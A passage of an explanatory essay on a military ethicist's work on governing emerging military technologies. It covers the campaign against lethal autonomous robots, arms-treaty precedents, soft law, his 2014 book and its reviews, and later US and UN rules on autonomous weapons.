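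Part of ICRAC's case was practical. Sharkey doubted that robots could distinguish civilians from fighters, and Sparrow doubted that they could make reliable judgments about proportionality. Asaro worried that leaders would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of their own citizens. Better technology might resolve Sharkey's and Sparrow's objections, but it would make the problem Asaro raised worse.

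Another part was moral. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website, Gubrud (2012) recalls proposing the rule "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a convention. The rule does not depend on how well robots perform, just as the retired officers' argument from honor did not depend on whether torture works.

Marchant and colleagues do not answer the moral argument directly. They write that the wisdom of a treaty is "far from clear" and that ICRAC, still small, had not gained enough momentum to bring one about. They concede that campaigners had succeeded before, with the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel land mines. They also object that arms treaties bind only states, while terrorists might use lethal robots, and that states can refuse to join or can withdraw. These objections are poor reasons to prefer voluntary rules, because terrorists can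 ignore those just as easily and states can ignore them without having to withdraw.

The difficulty of verification is a stronger objection. The article warns that inspectors struggle to enforce rules based on a technology's intended use. Much of the hardware and software in a lethal robot would also work in a cargo robot, and a software update might be enough to turn a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one. Inspectors might therefore be unable to tell which kind of robot they were counting.

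For governments that did want binding rules, the article gives a menu of six activities a treaty can restrict, with precedents for each:

| Activity | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | The Biological Weapons Convention bars members from making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. |
| Research and development | The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development of chemical weapons. Few treaties, if any, ban all useful research. |
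| Testing | The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. |
| Deployment | A 2002 treaty required the United States and Russia each to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. |
| Transfer | The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the recognized nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to anyone. |
| Use | A 1995 protocol bans the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but does not ban their development or storage. |

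The laser protocol belongs to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had more than 100 member states and allowed new protocols to be added. The article suggests that rules on robots might be added to this convention, and that the best argument for including them would be superfluous injury. The sentry example counts against this argument, since the robot's bullets were ordinary and the fault lay in choosing the target. The convention also covers weapons with indiscriminate effects, which seems a better basis for including robots.

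### Starting with soft law

Marchant and colleagues expected oversight to begin with soft law, though they did not prescribe one solution. Soft law consists of non-binding rules such as codes of conduct, as opposed to hard law, which is binding and includes treaties. Governments can adopt soft law quickly and revise it when the technology changes.

They give a good reason for starting early, from the technology scholar David Collingridge. Before people use a technology, they know too little about its dangers to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to control. Soft law lets governments begin regulating while they are still learning about the dangers.

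The authors' most successful example is genetic engineering. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much American medical research, turned them into stricter rules for the scientists it funded. Researchers around the world largely complied. The threat of losing a grant probably helped, but armies have no outside funder that could put the same pressure on them.

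A field can also have competing codes. Three groups had proposed different security codes for synthetic biology, and none had authority over the others. Marchant and colleagues accepted that a code alone would probably not ensure the proper use of lethal robots, but they thought governments would still learn about each other's intentions and limits by negotiating one.

Governments could also hold regular informal talks. The article's model is the Australia Group, in which officials from 41 countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons without legal obligation. Governments could also share technical information or agree to a limited moratorium on deployment.

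The most ambitious suggestion was a framework convention, a treaty that first sets up meetings and procedures and adds binding rules later. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a weak convention followed by the stricter Montreal Protocol. This is probably the best compromise between the authors and ICRAC, because reluctant states can join early and still face binding rules later. But the talks could go on for years while armies deploy the weapons.

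### The Miami conference

O'Meara continued to speak on the subject, including at a Pentagon robotics symposium in 2012. That April he joined a panel at We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy at the University of Miami. In *The Next Drones*, Iacovelli (2012) reports two of O'Meara's remarks and gives the title of his paper, which ended with "Some Cautions."

O'Meara told the audience that hundreds of thousands of people were alive because operators had learned to follow the law of war. Nobody can check that figure, because there is no count of the people soldiers chose not to kill, but the remark is consistent with his having taught this law abroad for about a decade. He also said that the rules protect soldiers on both sides, a point the retired officers had made in their case against torture.

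His confidence rested on trained people, and an army cannot train a robot in quite the same way. Someone has to turn the rules into software or keep a person in charge of the weapon. Another panelist, the law professor Markus Wagner, argued that a drone that could not distinguish civilians from fighters would be illegal. But Iacovelli also reports Wagner's example of a general who watches a distant compound on video for hours. The general can see civilians there, but he authorizes a strike because he reasons that the insurgents' weapons should have warned the civilians that the compound might be a target.

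## The 2014 book on military technologies and its reception

In *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century*, O'Meara (2014) extended his questions about robots to nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), cyberwar, human enhancement and non-lethal weapons. Palgrave Macmillan published the book that October in a series for works between a journal article and an ordinary academic book in length. It has seven chapters in 123 pages, so it covers each technology only briefly.

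O'Meara had been speaking on the subject for several years. In 2010 he gave a conference paper called "Seven Ethical Dilemmas Regarding Emerging Military Technologies" and spoke to a trade association for unmanned vehicles in Denver. In 2012 he lectured on new military technologies and the laws of war at the Chautauqua Institution in New York State. His résumé is the only source for these talks.

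### The genie and the shaman

The book opens with a parable. A new technology is magic to the general who orders it, the politician who pays for it and the person whose life it changes, like a genie offering three wishes. They have to choose quickly, and a bad choice may end in catastrophe. A shaman, who stands for the inventor, knows the genie's rules but is busy with new bottles and has hardly thought about anyone's wishes. He tells them, "You're on your own kid." The third chapter, "Innovators and Consumers," returns to these two groups.

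The parable describes a real division of responsibility. An engineer may understand how a targeting program works without knowing where a commander will use it, while the commander answers for the attack but can't inspect the program. A weapons review should bring the two kinds of knowledge together before the weapon is used. The parable fits a unit that buys a drone from a shop much better than an army that commissions its own weapons, since such an army writes the specifications, runs the tests and can refuse delivery.

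That second kind of purchase is central to the book. O'Meara argues that innovation is now "democratized," meaning that almost anyone can do it with few constraints, and that it flourishes where nobody regulates it. He writes cautiously that this "may well represent" a break with the past.

### Is open innovation new?

Most of the first chapter surveys how historians have explained the effect of technology on war. John Keegan starts with the bow, sling, dagger and mace, which appeared some 10,000 years ago, and says that iron later changed war again because it was cheaper and more widely available than bronze. Max Boot puts more weight on organization, arguing that great powers decline when they fail to exploit a military revolution. Williamson Murray argues that new weapons did little to decide the wars against Napoleon, but that industrial growth gave Britain the money to subsidize its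 allies.

Murray also argues that military research drove civilian technology from 1914 to 1989, whereas civilian industry led before 1914 and, with computers and communications, leads again. This matters for governance because a government that pays for a technology can keep it secret, attach conditions to the contract and have lawyers check the design early. If the technology comes from the civilian market, the government may not examine it until thousands of people already own it.

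But the history weakens the claim that any of this is new. Cheap iron put weapons into many more hands about 3,000 years ago, and Murray sees today's pattern as a return to an old one. Governments also wrote the Hague rules in the earlier period of civilian leadership, with mixed results. In 1899 they banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 Germany, whose dye industry made chlorine in bulk, released the gas from cylinders at Ypres and argued that the ban covered only projectiles. The main changes since then are how fast a design spreads and how much harm a small group can do with it.

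NATO (2020) similarly argued in its magazine that commercial technology, cleverly combined, gives states and non-state groups new ways to damage armed forces, civilians and critical infrastructure. This is a problem for rules based on the assumption that states are in charge. Nuclear inspectors can count enriched uranium because few places produce it, but they would have no comparable way to count copies of a computer program. The ethics of war rests on the same assumption. Allenby (2013), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, lists a public declaration by a proper authority among the traditional conditions for a just war, and an anonymous group of hackers has no such authority.

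The premise is too broad for five such different technologies. A teenager can write harmful software or modify a small drone, but making a new nanomaterial usually takes a laboratory and expensive equipment. States can also regulate private inventors who never signed a treaty, provided they can find them. Ordinary criminal law applies to these inventors, and the law of armed conflict binds organized rebel groups as well as governments. In 2004 the UN Security Council also required every state to forbid private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

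### Unanticipated consequences

The fourth chapter is called "Intended and Unanticipated Consequences." O'Meara had introduced the idea earlier, using iron as an example. Smiths wanted stronger tools and sharper edges, but iron tools also opened the hard soils of the steppe to farming, and cheap iron weapons made armies larger.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularized the phrase "unanticipated consequences" in 1936, gave several reasons why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. One is ignorance, and another is that they want the intended result so badly that they don't consider any other, which is a constant danger in war.

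Non-lethal weapons are an example, because the label describes only the effect the user hopes for. In October 2002 Chechen gunmen seized a Moscow theater with more than 800 people inside. Russian forces pumped in a gas to put everyone to sleep and then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. A dose that only sedates a healthy adult can kill someone who is weak, or who lies unconscious with a blocked airway, and nobody could control the dose in a crowded hall. The European Court of Human Rights later accepted the decision to use the gas but condemned the planning of the rescue, including the medical care.

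Enhancing soldiers can make it unclear who is responsible for their mistakes. In April 2002 an American pilot in Afghanistan bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise, killing four. Defense lawyers blamed the amphetamines that the Air Force gave pilots to keep them awake, and the Air Force denied that the pills had impaired anyone's judgment. If the military supplied a drug that contributed to such a mistake, it would be hard to blame only the person who took it.

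A cyberweapon can also spread far beyond its target. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had infected roughly 100,000 computers by September 2010. It did little physical damage elsewhere because its designers had programmed it to look for particular equipment. They had therefore foreseen part of the problem, but once the program had spread, strangers could study its methods.

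### Existing rules and future ones

The fifth chapter, "Contemporary Governance and Architecture," has nearly the same title as O'Meara's 2010 paper and 2011 chapter on robots. Looking at all five technologies makes the patchwork of rules more obvious, because some technologies have a detailed treaty and others have almost no rules.

Chemical non-lethal weapons have the clearest rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. Oddly, this means a soldier may shoot an enemy in a tunnel but may not drive him out with tear gas. The main reason for the ban is to prevent escalation, because troops who see a cloud coming can't tell whether it is tear gas or nerve gas and may respond with something worse.

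The same convention covers any toxic chemical intended to cause harm, whatever its form. A poison made of engineered nanoparticles would probably fall under it, even though the drafters did not mention nanotechnology. General wording like this stays applicable longer than the 1899 wording about projectiles.

No treaty dealt specifically with cyberwar when the book appeared. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), in which a group of experts set out how existing law applied to it, did not bind any government. Most of the experts thought that data was not an "object" in the legal sense, so deleting a civilian database might not count as attacking a civilian object.

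Ordinary drug law has sometimes been the most effective restraint on the US military's use of enhancement. The Pentagon ordered troops to take an anthrax vaccine and punished some who refused. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the compulsory program because the FDA, the civilian agency O'Meara had written about in 1980, had not properly approved the vaccine against inhaled anthrax.

The sixth chapter, "Arms around the Problem," covers past attempts at governance and options for the future. If O'Meara's premise is right, the 2011 article's preference for starting with soft law has another advantage, because a voluntary standard can come from the companies that make a product and reach every customer, including those no arms treaty binds. Laws take longer to write, but a manufacturer can't cancel them as it can a voluntary standard. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's small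 drones, for years programmed them not to fly near airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot could dismiss.

### Reviews and endorsements

José de Arimateia da Cruz (2015), a political scientist, gave the book a two-page review in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the Army War College, where O'Meara had studied. It seems to be the only independent review. The lack of others is weak evidence about the book's quality, since short academic books often receive little notice, but it suggests a small readership outside O'Meara's circle.

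Palgrave's page for the book quotes praise from Braden Allenby, Patrick Lin, George Lucas and Ronald Arkin, all of whom wrote the 2011 article on military robots with O'Meara. Lin had also co-edited the collection that contains O'Meara's chapter. They are informed reviewers but not independent ones. Arkin called it the first book he had seen that tackled "the big five technological threats" together, and Palgrave's description repeats much of his sentence.

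Lucas (2023) later addressed the same problem in *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*, which starts from the proverb that law and morality always lag behind innovation. He argues that proposals for new rules closely follow critics' anxieties, including the fear that a technology will spread and do unexpected damage.

### Enhanced soldiers and other advice

O'Meara's résumé lists three other pieces of work on these subjects and is the only source for his part in them. In 2011 he was a consultant on "Enhanced Warfighters: Risk, Ethics & Policy," a project funded by the Greenwall Foundation, which supports research in bioethics. Lin, the law professor Maxwell Mehlman and the philosopher Keith Abney published its report in 2013. They asked, among other things, whether an enhanced soldier might count as a new weapon and so need a weapons review. Such a review could make sense because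 a drug that makes soldiers more aggressive could affect civilians as much as a new rifle does. But calling a soldier a weapon is hard to reconcile with his rights as a patient, especially the right to refuse treatment.

He also reviewed a draft of the National Academies report *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* for the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science. The report covers much of the same ground as his book, including nanotechnology, robots, human enhancement and cyberweapons. The phrase "readily available" in its title matches his premise about open innovation. O'Meara dates his review to 2016, but this is almost certainly wrong, because the report came out in 2014 and the council's reviewers read drafts before publication.

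In 2018 he gave a lecture at the Australian Defence College titled "Who Does Your Ethics? Ethics and Military Technologies." The question is a good one for a military audience because the inventor, the buyer, the lawyer and the commander can each assume that another has dealt with the ethics. Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its officers work under a treaty duty to review new weapons.

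### Rules on autonomous weapons since the book

In November 2012, before the book appeared, the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department kept that standard when it revised the directive in January 2023. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, as well as realistic testing and a legal review. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and it does not bind foreign armies or private inventors.

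International talks have moved much more slowly. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum suggested in the 2011 article, first met on the subject in May 2014. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, which might or might not be a treaty, and to report to the convention's 2026 review conference. In September 2025, 42 countries said the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so a few unwilling states can delay the rest. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, though its resolutions do not oblige states to give up any weapon. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, published in the foreign policy journal *Orbis*, describes governments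 as "ineffectual" at regulating lethal autonomous weapons. That description is about right for the first decade of UN talks, though it is too harsh on the American directive.

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for O'Meara's premise. Volunteers and small companies have built attack drones from hobby parts, and some can follow a target by themselves after jamming cuts the radio link. But governments buy most of these drones, train the crews and choose where to send them. A treaty that bound only states would therefore still cover most of the autonomous weapons in that war, so the slow pace of negotiations in Geneva does more harm than the spread of the technology alone would suggest.
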